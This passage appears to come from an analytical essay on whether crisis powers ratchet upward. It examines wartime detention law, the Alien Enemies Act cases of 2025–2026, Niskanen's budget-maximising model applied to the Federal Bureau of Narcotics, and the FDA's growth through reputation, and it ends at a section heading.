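Later governments made little direct use of *Korematsu*, but they did use a similar ruling, *Ex parte Quirin* (1942), which had let a military commission try a group of German saboteurs. President George W. Bush relied on *Quirin* in 2001 to justify military commissions for terrorism suspects (Epstein, Ho and colleagues, *The Supreme Court During Crisis*, 2005). Jackson did not foresee one later use of *Korematsu* itself. The opinion had described laws aimed at a single racial group as suspect, and the Court cited it in 1954 when it ended school segregation in Washington.

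### Giving up the power to intern

Congress at first extended the government's power to detain people. In 1950, over President Truman's veto, it authorised the detention of likely spies and saboteurs in a future emergency, and the government prepared six camps. No president used the law. In 1971, after a campaign that Japanese Americans helped lead, Congress repealed it and passed the Non-Detention Act, which forbids the government to detain a citizen unless an act of Congress allows it. In 1976 Congress repealed the wartime law under which Korematsu had been convicted.

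In 1984 a federal judge threw out Korematsu's conviction because government lawyers had withheld evidence from the Supreme Court. Congress apologised for the internment in 1988 and granted $20,000 to each surviving internee. More than 80,000 people received the money.

The Supreme Court repudiated *Korematsu* only in 2018, in *Trump v. Hawaii*, which upheld President Trump's ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that *Korematsu* "was gravely wrong the day it was decided". Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that the majority had accepted a weak national security claim, much as the Court had in 1944. Roberts answered that forcing citizens into camps because of their race had nothing to do with deciding which foreigners to admit.

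The Non-Detention Act also offers limited protection, because it covers only citizens and Congress can override it by passing another law. In 2004, in *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld*, five justices held that Congress had done so when it authorised force against those behind the September 11 attacks, although that law did not mention detaining citizens. The Court still required that the detainee, Yaser Hamdi, have a chance to contest the government's case.

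### The argument for a ratchet

Almost everyone in the dispute agrees that governments restrict liberties in emergencies and that courts often let them. According to the ratchet argument, some of these restrictions outlast the emergency, so the next one begins with liberties already reduced.

The legal scholar Oren Gross argued in *Chaos and Rules* (2003) that governments cannot keep emergency rules apart from ordinary ones. Emergencies rarely have a clear end, and officials extend powers first used against one group to others. As people get used to measures that once looked extreme, a government that wants to show it is responding to the next crisis has to go further. Gross proposed that officials who think a disaster requires them to break the law should do so openly and let the public judge them afterwards, which would leave the law itself unchanged.

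British limits on detention without charge fit the kind of pattern Gross had in mind. After bombs killed 21 people in two Birmingham pubs in 1974, Parliament let the police hold terrorism suspects for up to seven days. It called the law temporary, but kept renewing or replacing it until it passed a permanent one in 2000. Parliament raised the limit to 14 days in 2003 and 28 in 2006. In 2011 the government let the 28-day limit lapse, and the maximum fell back to 14 days, still twice the 1974 limit. Terrorism remained a serious threat in 2011, so some of the increase since 1974 may be a response to continuing danger.

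Another legal scholar, Bruce Ackerman, feared a cycle in which each terrorist attack brings repressive laws, the laws fail to prevent the next attack, and politicians respond with harsher ones. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), he proposed making emergency powers harder to keep the longer they last. The president could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of Congress could then extend the emergency for about two months. The next renewal would need 60%, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. At 80%, 88 of the 435 members of the House could end an emergency by voting against renewal, whereas under the present rules 146 members can keep one going with the president's support.

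Ackerman's scheme, which requires increasingly large majorities to renew emergency powers, would probably not have prevented the internment. It restrains a government only when a fair number of legislators object, and in March 1942 both houses of Congress approved by voice vote, with very little debate, the penalties for disobeying the army. The scheme might have ended the camps sooner, once few people still expected an invasion.

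### Posner and Vermeule's objections

The best-known attack on the ratchet argument is *Accommodating Emergencies*, by the law professors Posner and Vermeule (2003). They defend judges who defer to the executive in an emergency, a practice they call accommodation. The alternative is strict enforcement, where judges apply the same rules as in peacetime. Posner and Vermeule accept that deference will lead to some violations of rights, but think these can be worth it when the danger is great and the government has to act fast.

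Posner and Vermeule mainly object that the ratchet theory lacks a mechanism. A legislature that can expand the executive's powers after an attack can also cut them when the danger passes, and they see no good explanation for why it would only expand them. They also find it implausible that people would consent to emergency changes without considering what might follow. If everyone knew that temporary powers become permanent, legislators would grant fewer or attach firmer limits.

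They offer another explanation for the growth of executive power: long-run changes in technology and population. This is close to Cowen's argument about public spending. They add that believers in the ratchet overlook trends in the other direction, above all the growth of individual rights. American history has good examples of this growth. The government prosecuted some 2,000 people under its wartime speech laws during and just after the First World War, but opponents of the Vietnam War could say much harsher things with far less risk.

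The objection about mechanism is weaker than it looks. At least for powers granted by statute, the mechanism works mainly in one direction, because an emergency makes it easier to pass a law but the end of the emergency does not make it easier to repeal one. Posner and Vermeule nearly concede the first point in *Emergencies and political change*, their reply to the legal scholar Mark Tushnet. They agree that emergencies widen what is politically possible, and stress that this can do good by freeing a government from a stagnant status quo. But after the crisis, a law without an expiry date stays in force unless Congress repeals it, and the president can veto the repeal.

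Even so, the powers were not necessarily a mistake. In the same reply, Posner and Vermeule suggest that people who support more security at a moderate cost to liberty may simply have recalculated the costs. Vermeule (2008) later asked more precisely whether executives, who usually gain authority in emergencies, gain more than rational legislators would give them. Legislators sometimes refuse to grant such authority. In November 2005, four months after the London bombings, the House of Commons rejected the government's request to hold suspects for 90 days without charge.

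The internment counts against this defence of deference. In the early 1980s, a commission set up by Congress concluded that military necessity had not justified it, and blamed racial prejudice, wartime hysteria and poor political leadership. This finding supports the argument that frightened people choose bad policies, an objection to deference that is separate from the ratchet argument and that Posner and Vermeule also reject. The internment is better evidence of panic than of a ratchet, since the camps closed soon after the war and the country later apologised for them.

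### Learning from past excesses

Some scholars think that, contrary to the ratchet theory, people tolerate less from their government in each new war because they decide that it went too far in the last one. Jack Goldsmith and Cass Sunstein made this case in *Military Tribunals and Legal Culture* (2002). When Roosevelt set up a military commission for the German saboteurs in 1942, newspapers and lawyers mostly approved. When Bush announced his own commissions in 2001, many of them objected at once. Goldsmith and Sunstein thought that Americans had come to trust their government less and value civil liberties more, although they noted that the threat seemed greater in 1942.

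Tushnet was less optimistic. In *Defending Korematsu?* (2003), he accepted that Americans learn from these episodes, but thought they mostly learn not to repeat the same mistake. A new threat brings a new policy, which people recognise as excessive only later.

The response to September 11 fits Tushnet's account well. The country had learned not to lock up citizens for their ancestry, but was much less careful with noncitizens. The government did not intern Arab or Muslim citizens as a group, and officials and journalists often mentioned the Japanese American case as a warning. It did, however, detain 762 foreigners on immigration charges in connection with the investigation, many for months, and almost none had any link to terrorism.

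Posner and Vermeule also reject the learning theory, which they see as a ratchet that favours liberty. They see no reason to attribute any expansion of rights over the past century to a series of emergencies.

### The Supreme Court in wartime

Until 2005, writers on this subject mostly argued from a handful of famous cases. Chief Justice Rehnquist, for instance, compared *Quirin* and *Korematsu*, which the government won during a war, with two cases it lost after a war had ended. Relying on famous cases creates the same problem as judging emergency powers only by the ones that survived.

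Epstein and her colleagues instead used every civil rights and liberties case that the Supreme Court heard and decided with a signed opinion from 1941 to 2001, 3,344 in all. They wanted to know how war changed the chance that the person claiming a right would win. For any case *i*:

effect of warᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

Y is 1 if the Court sides with the person challenging the government and 0 otherwise. Yᵢ(1) is the result of case i in wartime, and Yᵢ(0) is the result of the same case in peacetime. Justice Jackson wrote in his *Korematsu* dissent that he supposed the Court would refuse to enforce such a law in peacetime. If he was right, Korematsu lost in wartime but would have won in peacetime, so the effect of war in his case was 0 − 1 = −1.

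The Court decides each case only once, so nobody can compare its wartime and peacetime rulings on the same case. Comparing the averages for war and peace would mislead, because the justices who sat during most of these wars were unusually liberal. Epstein and her colleagues therefore matched wartime cases with similar peacetime ones, based on the politics of the middle justice, the lower court's ruling, the year, and whether the decision made the front page of the New York Times. They might pair a case from the autumn of 1972, during the Vietnam War, with one from the autumn of 1973.

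| Type of case | Effect of war on the chance of winning |
|---|---|
| All cases unrelated to the war | −10 percentage points |
| Free speech and religion | −13 |
| Civil rights | −10 |
| Criminal procedure | −8 |
| Due process | +3 (could be chance) |
| Cases arising from the war | −1 (could be chance) |

The 10-point fall in ordinary cases has a margin of error of about 6 points. Other ways of matching gave falls of 7 to 16 points. The largest came from the strictest comparison, which used only terms in which a war began or ended.

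Surprisingly, war made no detectable difference to cases that arose from it, such as those about the draft or the internment. Epstein and her colleagues suggest that in these cases the justices stop weighing liberty against security and ask whether Congress authorised what the executive did. *Endo* and *Hamdi* both fit this idea. But the estimate is based on only 62 matched cases and has a margin of error of about 24 points, so the true effect could easily be a fall as large as the one in ordinary cases. A simpler model using all 134 war-related cases estimated a 9-point rise, which could also be chance.

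These results partly support each side. Gross argued that judges in ordinary criminal cases would worry about the fight against terrorism, and the fall in ordinary cases is what one would expect if emergencies spill over in this way. He also expected the effect to grow from one crisis to the next, but it was consistent in the Second World War and small in Vietnam. The steady decline predicted by the learning theory did not occur either.

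This evidence favors Posner and Vermeule's argument most, because support for rights seemed to recover once a war ended. Levey (2013) found the same pattern after September 11, when the Court became more conservative in civil liberties and criminal cases for only two terms.

This finding is weaker evidence against a ratchet than it seems. Epstein and her colleagues compared wartime cases with peacetime cases from nearby years to control for slow changes in the law. If a war permanently weakened the protection of rights, later peacetime cases would be affected too, and the comparison would miss much of the damage. Counting wins is also a poor way to measure the rules that judges leave behind. *Quirin* was a single defeat in 1942, but it was still useful to a president in 2001. Epstein and her colleagues seem to share the concern, since they advise judges to give wartime rulings less weight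 in ordinary cases.

### The Alien Enemies Act in 2025

In 1798, when Congress expected a war with France, it passed several laws against foreigners and critics of the government. The Sedition Act had an expiry date and lapsed in 1801, but the Alien Enemies Act had none and is still in force. It applies during a declared war, or when a foreign nation or government attempts or threatens an "invasion or predatory incursion". The president may then detain and remove the hostile country's citizens who are 14 or older and have not become US citizens.

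Before 2025, presidents had used the Alien Enemies Act only in the War of 1812 and the two world wars, but its use continued after the fighting in World War II ended. In 1948, three years after Germany surrendered, the Supreme Court let the Truman administration deport a German under the act because the war had not formally ended.

In March 2025 President Trump applied the Alien Enemies Act to members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, which he said was invading the United States at the direction of Venezuela's government. The United States was not at war with Venezuela. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, notes that earlier presidents had applied the act to all citizens of an enemy nation, never to a subset.

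On 15 March the government flew more than 100 Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador without giving them a chance to show that they were not gang members. A federal judge, James Boasberg, ordered a halt while planes were in the air, but they did not turn back. The courts then dealt with the act as follows:

| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2025 | Supreme Court | Lifted Boasberg's orders 5–4, but required notice and time to go to court |
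| 19 April 2025 | Supreme Court | Barred removals of a group held in northern Texas |
| 2 September 2025 | Fifth Circuit, three judges | Found no invasion or predatory incursion |
| 30 September 2025 | Fifth Circuit, full court | Cancelled that ruling and agreed to rehear the case |
| 13 August 2026 | Fifth Circuit, full court | Dismissed the case without deciding whether the president had acted lawfully |

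*W.M.M. v. Trump* (2026) ended because the government had deported all three plaintiffs under ordinary immigration law, which the Supreme Court had expressly allowed. Chief Judge Elrod explained that an order against removal under the 1798 act could no longer help them. Judge James Ho agreed, but would also have upheld the proclamation because he thinks judges should defer when a president declares an invasion.

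The law professor Steve Vladeck, a critic of the policy, sees this as a practical defeat for the government in *The end of the alien enemies*. As far as is publicly known, the government has removed nobody under the act since 15 March 2025. All nine justices agreed that detainees could challenge their removal in court, which is some evidence that the Court has learned since 1944. But no court has held the proclamation unlawful in a ruling that binds other courts, so this president or a later one could try again. Vladeck thinks the government let the case lapse because it expected to lose in the Supreme Court.

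The rulings also did not undo what had already happened to the men on the planes. In September 2026, an appeals court in Washington heard arguments about whether Boasberg could continue investigating officials for contempt. Most of the judges seemed inclined to let him, according to News From The States' *Appeals court poised to allow contempt probe of DHS deportation flights* (2026).

The episode also exposes a gap in Posner and Vermeule's case for deference. They argue that judges should defer because a real emergency calls for speed, but here the main question was whether there was an invasion at all. If judges defer on that question too, as Ho proposes, a president can obtain wartime powers by describing an ordinary problem as a war.

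### Authority that outlasts its use

Americans had more protection against detention and censorship in 1975 than in 1940, even though the country had fought three more wars. The Supreme Court's wartime caution seems to fade after the war ends, and Congress repealed the two laws most closely tied to the internment. This evidence contradicts the strongest version of the ratchet claim, that each emergency leaves people with fewer liberties than before.

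A narrower version of the ratchet argument is still defensible, and it is close to Jackson's. A government may stop using a power while the statute or ruling behind it stays in force, and a later government can then apply it to a different danger, as Bush did with *Quirin* and Trump did with the Alien Enemies Act. In this version, the ratchet applies to the government's legal powers, which can stay broad for decades even after people regain their freedom in practice.

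Whether a crisis power survives probably depends partly on whom it threatens. Japanese Americans were citizens who could vote, lobby and sue, and they spent decades getting the internment laws repealed and the government to apologise. The Alien Enemies Act applies only to foreigners, mostly those from a hostile country, and few politicians want to defend them. The lessons drawn after 1945 also favoured citizens, since the Non-Detention Act protects only them.

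Judges can narrow an old power without repealing it, as the Supreme Court did in April 2025 by requiring notice and a hearing. The Court may soon clarify how much further they will go. According to Law360's *Justices Will Review If Trump Can Bypass Asylum At Border*, it has agreed to review a separate proclamation in which Trump declared an invasion and restricted entry to the country.

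## The Federal Bureau of Narcotics and budget-seeking agencies

Presidents held most of the powers described so far, but permanent agencies can also have reasons to want new duties, especially when money is short. In 1937 Congress passed a tax that in effect banned marijuana across the United States. Harry Anslinger, who ran the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, supported it. The sociologist Donald Dickson argued in 1968 that the bureau had sought the law because its budget was shrinking. The same year, the economist William Niskanen published what became the standard theory of budget-seeking officials. The bureau's budgets provide little support for either explanation.

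### Anslinger's bureau

The bureau grew out of a scandal. According to The Nation's *Federal Narcotics Czar*, a grand jury found strong signs that federal narcotics officials were working with illegal sellers. In June 1930 Congress moved drug enforcement from the Prohibition Bureau to a new bureau in the Treasury. Anslinger started with 271 agents and a budget of about $1.7 million, according to the DEA Museum's *Narcotics Enforcement in the 1930s*.

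His agents enforced the Harrison Act of 1914, which controlled opium and cocaine through taxes and registration but did not cover marijuana. *The Marijuana Conviction* (Bonnie and Whitebread, 1974) explains that the bureau avoided asking for a federal marijuana law in 1930 and 1931 because it doubted that one would be constitutional and feared the drug companies' influence. The legal doubts were reasonable, since one judge had ruled that the government could not hold private citizens for possessing narcotics because the Harrison Act did not allow them to register (DEA, *The Early Years*, 2026). The bureau urged the states to pass their own laws instead, and by 1937 at least 41 had banned marijuana.

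The federal bill that the Senate Finance Committee considered in July 1937 was also a tax. It charged registered buyers $1 an ounce and unregistered buyers $100, which was far more than marijuana cost. That month a popular magazine published Anslinger's article "Marijuana: Assassin of Youth", which blamed the drug for several killings. The American Medical Association opposed the bill, but it became law in August.

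The sociologist Howard Becker had described Anslinger's bureau as a "moral entrepreneur", someone who campaigns to turn a view of right and wrong into a rule. Dickson (1968), in *Bureaucracy and morality*, thought money explained more of the bureau's behavior. In his account, the bureau responded to a falling budget by trying to appear more necessary and widen its work. He pointed out that most of its publicity came after the Marihuana Tax Act, whereas a moral crusader would have tried to persuade the public first. The main index of American magazines lists only seven articles on marijuana or hashish between 1920 and August 1937, when the act became law.

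### The budgets before and after 1937

| Fiscal year | Bureau's budget | Date of the funding act |
|---|---|---|
| At its founding | $1,712,998 | 1930 |
| 1936 | $1,249,470 | May 1935 |
| 1937 | $1,275,000 | June 1936 |
| 1938 | $1,267,600 | May 1937 |
| 1939 | $1,267,600 | March 1938 |

The first figure is from the DEA Museum and the others are from the Treasury's regular funding acts, which leave out any money Congress added during the year.

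Dickson was right that the bureau's budget had fallen. It was down about a quarter since 1930, but consumer prices had fallen by about a sixth, so the real cut was closer to a tenth. The decline had also mostly stopped before the marijuana campaign. Congress gave the bureau $1.25 million (U.S. Congress, 1935), added 2% the next year (U.S. Congress, 1936), and cut less than 1% the following spring.

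The new law did not bring the bureau more money in the next regular budget. In March 1938, Congress added the marijuana tax to the list of laws the bureau had to enforce (U.S. Congress, 1938), but gave the bureau the same sum as *Making appropriations for the Treasury and Post Office Departments* (U.S. Congress, 1937) had the year before. The 1938 act gave the customs service about 1% more and the Coast Guard 3% more, so a general shortage of money at the Treasury does not explain the bureau's flat budget. Dickson could still argue that the law saved the bureau from a cut, or that Anslinger had hoped for an increase and didn't get one.

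John Galliher and Allynn Walker replied to Dickson in 1977 that the law had not enlarged the bureau's budget. They also found little sign of a national panic or a large press campaign before it passed. They thought the law was mostly symbolic and that Congress passed it easily because it seemed to cost little and few people objected. Jerome Himmelstein, who wrote about the dispute in the early 1980s, thought the bureau shaped the law and the public's image of marijuana. But he doubted that it was trying to expand, since it had spent years trying to leave control of the drug to the states.

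Musto (1972), in *The History of the Marihuana Tax Act of 1937*, attributed the law largely to pressure from enforcement agencies and other groups who feared that Mexicans were spreading the drug. He also cited evidence that the bureau had resisted the work of enforcing it. The DEA Museum agrees that Anslinger worried about enforcing another law with so few agents. Unlike Musto, the museum has an interest in making Anslinger look cautious, because the bureau's successor runs it.

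The evidence of reluctance weakens Dickson's argument more than the flat budget does, because an agency can want money and fail to get it. Anslinger may have come to support a federal law for other reasons, such as protecting the bureau's reputation once the states and the press were treating marijuana as a serious problem.

### Niskanen's model

Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, assumed that the head of an agency wants the largest possible budget. He argued that an official's pay, power and public reputation all tend to rise with the budget, as does the ability to make changes in the public interest. Niskanen, who had worked as an analyst in the Defense Department, noted that the most distinguished public servants of recent years had greatly increased their budgets.

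An agency usually offers the legislature a whole year's work for a single sum, rather than pricing each item separately as a shop does. It is often the only supplier, and only its own staff know what the work costs. It can therefore make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, exaggerating the cost of any smaller programme so that the large one looks like the only sensible choice. Legislators are especially vulnerable to this when they are buying something unfamiliar, such as the testing of AI models, because they have no other price to compare.

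Suppose the legislature values Q units of an agency's work at

benefit = 100Q − Q²/2

and the work costs

cost = 60Q

The first unit is worth almost 100, and each one after it is worth about 1 less. The best amount to buy is where the next unit is worth just what it costs:

100 − Q = 60, so Q = 40

The benefit is then 3,200 and the cost 2,400, which leaves a surplus of 800. But legislators would accept a much larger programme if the only alternative were nothing at all. The agency can therefore expand until the total benefit only just covers the total cost:

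100Q − Q²/2 = 60Q, so Q = 80

The budget is now 4,800. The surplus is zero because the last 40 units cost 2,400 but are worth only 1,600, and this loss of 800 cancels the gain on the first 40. An auditor would still find no waste, since the agency does every unit of work as cheaply as possible.

| Situation | Best output | Agency's output | Budget | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 | 80 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
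| Cost falls to 30 a unit | 70 | 100 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| First unit worth 110 instead of 100 | 50 | 100 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

If the cost falls to 30, the agency stops at 100 units, because the legislature won't pay any more for additional work. Its budget is then 2,000 more than it needs. Niskanen called this excess "fat" and expected the agency to hide it.

The last row could describe a crisis, when people value the agency's work more. The best output rises by 10 units, but the agency's output rises by 20. When the danger passes and the value returns to 100, the agency's output falls back to 80. So the basic model explains why an agency might be too large, but not why it would stay larger after an emergency. Niskanen noted that he had left out how budgets change over time.

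The model produces a ratchet only if the agency persuades the legislature that its work is still as valuable as it was in the crisis. Niskanen expected agencies to promote their own work, with help from the people who sell them labour and supplies. Anslinger's magazine article was promotion of this kind, but Congress limited the bureau's spending on such efforts. Each funding act from 1935 to 1938 allowed the bureau no more than $10,000, less than 1% of its budget, for spreading information and appealing to people to obey the law.

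### What else officials might want

A large budget is not much use to an official who has little choice about how to spend it. In *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, the economist David Friedman imagines two officials. Abe has $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms, while Bernie has only $1 million but doesn't have to produce anything. Most people would rather be Bernie because he has more money to spend as he chooses.

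Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger had made this criticism in 1974. They argued that officials want a large discretionary budget, the difference between what an agency receives and the lowest cost of doing its work. In the example, with Q units of output, this is

(100Q − Q²/2) − 60Q = 40Q − Q²/2

Discretionary money, the budget minus the cost of the work, is largest at 40 units, where it equals 800. An official who cared only about discretionary money would therefore choose the best output for society, but would charge 3,200 for work that costs 2,400. An official who also liked running a large programme would choose an output between 40 and 80. At 60 units, for instance, the budget would be 4,200, of which 600 would be discretionary.

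Niskanen accepted much of this in 1975. The political scientist David Weimer, a former student of his, recalls that he had been troubled that agencies in his original model usually worked efficiently, even though they did too much. In the revised version, officials cannot legally take the spare money as pay, so they take it as perks or an easier life, with more staff than the work requires. They also have a reason to hide it, because legislators who learned the true cost would offer less the next year.

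The original theory predicts that an agency will produce too much, while the revised version allows it to produce the right amount at too high a price. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs to know what the work should have cost, but under the theory, the agency hides that information.

The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy went further, arguing that senior officials care more about the kind of work they do than about the size of their budgets. Most new money goes to junior staff, contractors or benefit claimants, while the senior official who fought for it mainly gets more to manage. Officials would often rather run a small office close to ministers, work on interesting policy questions and hand the routine work to someone else. Dunleavy called this bureau-shaping. From 1988 the British government moved much of its routine work out of the main departments and into separate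 agencies, and most senior civil servants did not resist very hard.

Dunleavy's idea fits Anslinger better than Niskanen's does. In 1931 Anslinger helped negotiate an international drug treaty in Geneva. In a lecture the following year, he urged the government to leave street dealers to the local police while his agents pursued international traffickers. Marijuana grew in the United States and sold cheaply, so enforcement would have meant many minor cases. But with so few agents, he had a practical reason to make the same choice, whatever work he preferred.

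### Legislatures that bargain back

Niskanen's model also makes the legislature strangely passive. Miller and Moe (1983) pointed out in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* that the legislature reveals the most it would pay for every possible amount of work and then lets the agency choose. Niskanen replied that specialist committees attract members who want more of an agency's work than most legislators do, and that these committees give the whole legislature a yes-or-no vote. Miller and Moe answered that the committee, not the agency, would then control the offer. They added that research on Congress had mostly found the committees in charge of spending to be frugal.

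The outcome is very different if legislators don't reveal how much they value the work, and instead ask the agency for a price per unit before deciding how much to buy. At the true cost of 60, they would buy 40 units for 2,400. If the agency claimed that each unit cost 70, they would buy only 30 for 2,100. An agency that wants the largest budget should therefore report its true cost, which leads to the best output and half its earlier budget.

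Bargaining can also leave an agency too small. If the true cost is 30 per unit, the agency gets its largest budget by quoting 50. The legislature then buys 50 units, although the best amount would be 70. Miller and Moe concluded that government growth depends mainly on how legislatures organise themselves and oversee agencies, and they mostly blamed these factors for excessive government.

Congress gave the Federal Bureau of Narcotics a new law to enforce but no additional money to enforce it, which would be hard to explain if the bureau had been making take-it-or-leave-it offers. Legislators could have wanted the law for their own reasons, such as pleasing voters who feared the drug, without wanting to pay for its enforcement.

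### Testing the theory

The economist Thomas McGuire published the first direct tests of Niskanen's theory in 1981. One examined how an agency responds to a change in unit cost. The model predicts that output will change by a larger percentage than unit cost whenever the budget only just covers total cost. In the original example, a 10% fall in unit cost, from 60 to 54, raises output by 15%, from 80 to 92.

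McGuire found that existing research on public services did not support this prediction, or a related one about how many people governments employ. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the model. A defender could reply that many agencies have larger budgets than their work requires, in which case the model predicts no response to small changes in cost. But then the theory is consistent with both a large response and none, which makes it much harder to refute.

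In 1991 the political scientists André Blais and Stéphane Dion edited a book that reviewed two decades of such research, and Weimer describes the record as mixed. Officials did often ask for larger budgets, but there was little sign that those whose agencies grew earned more or were promoted faster. Niskanen contributed a chapter in which he accepted that some officials are zealots for their agency's work and said that he had himself been a zealot for efficiency.

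An official who believes in the work may ask for just as much money as one who wants a better career, so budget requests do not show which motive an official has. But if the agency's mission lost its purpose, the careerist would look for a new mission, while the believer might be content to finish the job.

In *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat* (2002), Julie Dolan tested what officials want more directly, by comparing the spending preferences of senior federal executives with those of the public. The executives preferred less spending than the public did in most broad areas, even in those their own departments handled. This counts against the idea that senior officials generally want a bigger government, but it is weaker evidence about how they behave at budget time. An executive might want the country to spend less on health and still ask for a larger budget for his own office. Senior executives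 are also better paid than most people and may be more aware of what programmes cost.

### Survival and closure

Agencies cannot always protect their budgets. Lewis's count, described earlier, showed that closures are common, although Kaufman's 1976 study had suggested they were rare. Lewis also found that an agency was more likely to be closed when opponents of the politicians who had created it came to power. Budget-seeking does little to explain this, because an agency wants to survive whichever party is in power.

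Neither count includes the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, which was founded after Kaufman's 1923 list and gone before his 1973 one, and which predates the 1946 start of Lewis's count. In 1968 President Johnson merged it with a drug unit from the health department to form a new bureau in the Justice Department. Recording this merger as the death of an agency would wrongly suggest that federal drug enforcement had shrunk. The Supreme Court struck down a central part of the marijuana tax in 1969, but Congress replaced the tax with a direct ban the following year. By 1973, when another merger created the Drug Enforcement Administration, the federal government had about 1,470 drug agents, more than five times as many as Anslinger had started with.

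Most of this growth came after Anslinger retired in 1962, when his bureau still had only about 300 agents. June (2018), in *Protecting Some and Policing Others*, traces the later expansion of federal policing to changes in narcotics and medicine laws in the 1950s and 1960s. Drug use was also rising, so part of the growth was a response to a larger problem. The 1937 law gave the government a power that later politicians chose to fund, but it added little to the budget of the bureau that first held it.

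The new bureau had some of the advantages that Niskanen described. In 1970 members of the House Appropriations Committee asked its director, John Ingersoll, why arrests had fallen although his operating budget had risen by 50%. According to the blog Past Daily, he pointed to the street value of the drugs his agents had seized, and Congress was satisfied. An agency that chooses how to measure its own results can make it very hard for legislators to tell what they are paying for.

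The 2025 closure of the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID) shows that a large budget does not guarantee an agency's survival. President Kennedy founded it in 1961, partly to compete with the Soviet Union for influence in poor countries, and it outlasted the Soviet Union by more than thirty years. By 2023 it was managing roughly $40 billion a year. In March 2025 the Trump administration announced it was cancelling 83% of the agency's programmes, and on 1 July the State Department took over the rest.

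Lewis's finding about hostile politicians explains USAID's closure better than Niskanen's model. USAID passed most of its money on to contractors, charities and international organisations, and the people who gained most lived abroad and could not vote in American elections. Contractors and charities sued but did not save the agency. Most of its work ended with it, whereas the narcotics bureau's work had continued and grown under another name. But Congress never voted to abolish USAID, and the 1961 law that authorises foreign aid remained in force after the agency closed.

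## The Food and Drug Administration and the pursuit of reputation

Congress gave the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) much greater powers in 1938 and again in 1962, each time after a medicine caused a disaster. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter attributes the agency's rise mainly to its reputation. In his account, officials who have earned trust can win new powers and more freedom to use them, but they may turn down work that could embarrass them. His theory can therefore explain why an agency might not want to grow, which is hard to explain if officials try to maximize their budgets.

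### The elixir deaths and the 1938 act

In the autumn of 1937 the Massengill company of Tennessee sold a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a new drug for infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze, and the company had not tested the mixture for safety. More than 100 people died. The law did not require a safety test, and the FDA could seize the medicine only because it was sold as an "elixir," which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not. Nearly all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search for the medicine, and they recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons.

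FDA officials had wanted a stronger law for years. According to the FDA's own history, a bill had been stuck in Congress for five years, and a reporter had nicknamed an exhibit of harmful but legal products "The American Chamber of Horrors". In *Power to the People or to the Professionals?*, a review of Carpenter's history of the agency, Melnick (2011) describes how officials used the deaths to revive the bill. The largest group of victims was African-American men who had taken the drug for venereal disease, but officials drew attention to a photogenic white girl from Oklahoma.

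The disaster also changed what was in the bill. The 1938 act required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. *Elixirs, diluents* explains that this turned the FDA from an agency that mostly confiscated bad drugs into one that evaluated new ones. Congress would probably have passed some version of the bill without the deaths, since most of the arguments over it had been resolved by 1937, as FDA Consumer's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981) notes. But that version might not have included the safety review, which became the main source of the agency's power.

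### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Thalidomide, a sedative that a German company began selling in 1957, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. The Merrell company applied to sell it in the United States in 1960. Under the 1938 act, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. She was still asking for evidence in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked the drug to the birth defects. By then Merrell had given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on their patients.

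A Washington Post story made Kelsey famous in July 1962. Melnick notes that congressional staff had given the reporter the story to help pass a new drug law. The amendments Congress passed that October required companies to show that a drug was safe and, through well-controlled studies, that it worked. They also ended automatic approval and required researchers to get consent from most people in drug trials.

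Before the 1962 law, the FDA had already begun to judge whether drugs worked. Officials argued that they could not assess a drug's safety without considering its intended use, and that a use counted only if the drug was effective for it. Carpenter therefore sees the law as confirming a power the agency had largely taken. Kelsey's appointment was part of the same change, because her superiors wanted reviewers with strong scientific training who would be tough on companies.

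The FDA's success with thalidomide was partly luck. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, points out that the agency never rejected the drug and might eventually have approved it. It quotes two drug researchers who think even the 1962 rules would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because animal tests could easily have missed the danger. But the public credited the agency with protecting American children, and Congress rewarded it.

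Officials widened their authority between the two laws and after the second, which is better evidence of bureaucratic growth than the survival of the laws. The laws' survival is not good evidence of a ratchet, because companies keep inventing drugs and the danger has never passed.

### Four kinds of reputation

Carpenter defines a reputation as the set of beliefs that an audience holds about an organisation, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Harvard professor Daniel Carpenter offers a piercing analysis of the FDA*. The FDA's audiences include Congress, the courts, journalists, scientists, drug companies and patients. They care about different things, so an agency can impress one while disappointing another. Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin* lists the four kinds of reputation in Carpenter's theory:

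| Kind of reputation | The audience's question | What could damage it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Does the agency get its decisions right? | An approved drug kills patients. |
| Technical | Does it have the knowledge and methods it needs? | Outside scientists find mistakes in its reviews. |
| Procedural | Does it follow accepted rules? | Political appointees overrule its reviewers. |
| Moral | Is it honest, and does it care about the people it protects? | Patients die while waiting for a drug. |

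A good reputation makes an agency more powerful because politicians are reluctant to overrule experts the public trusts. It also helps the agency recruit good staff and gives companies a reason to comply before anyone orders them to. A company may drop a promising drug because it expects the FDA to reject it, so the agency can influence research without making a decision.

The 1962 law required "well-controlled" studies but gave FDA officials little guidance on what that meant. They took it to mean randomised trials, usually with a placebo, in which neither doctors nor patients know who is getting the drug. Regulators around the world now use the same approach. The FDA also told universities and hospitals to set up boards to review experiments on people. Carpenter counted about 5,000 of these boards, which gave the small agency influence over research that its own staff could never have inspected.

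This is a clear case of widening, and it required few resources from the agency. Officials achieved most of it through forms, guidance and professional contacts, so a scholar who looked only at the FDA's budget or at new statutes would miss much of it.

### Why officials ask for more evidence

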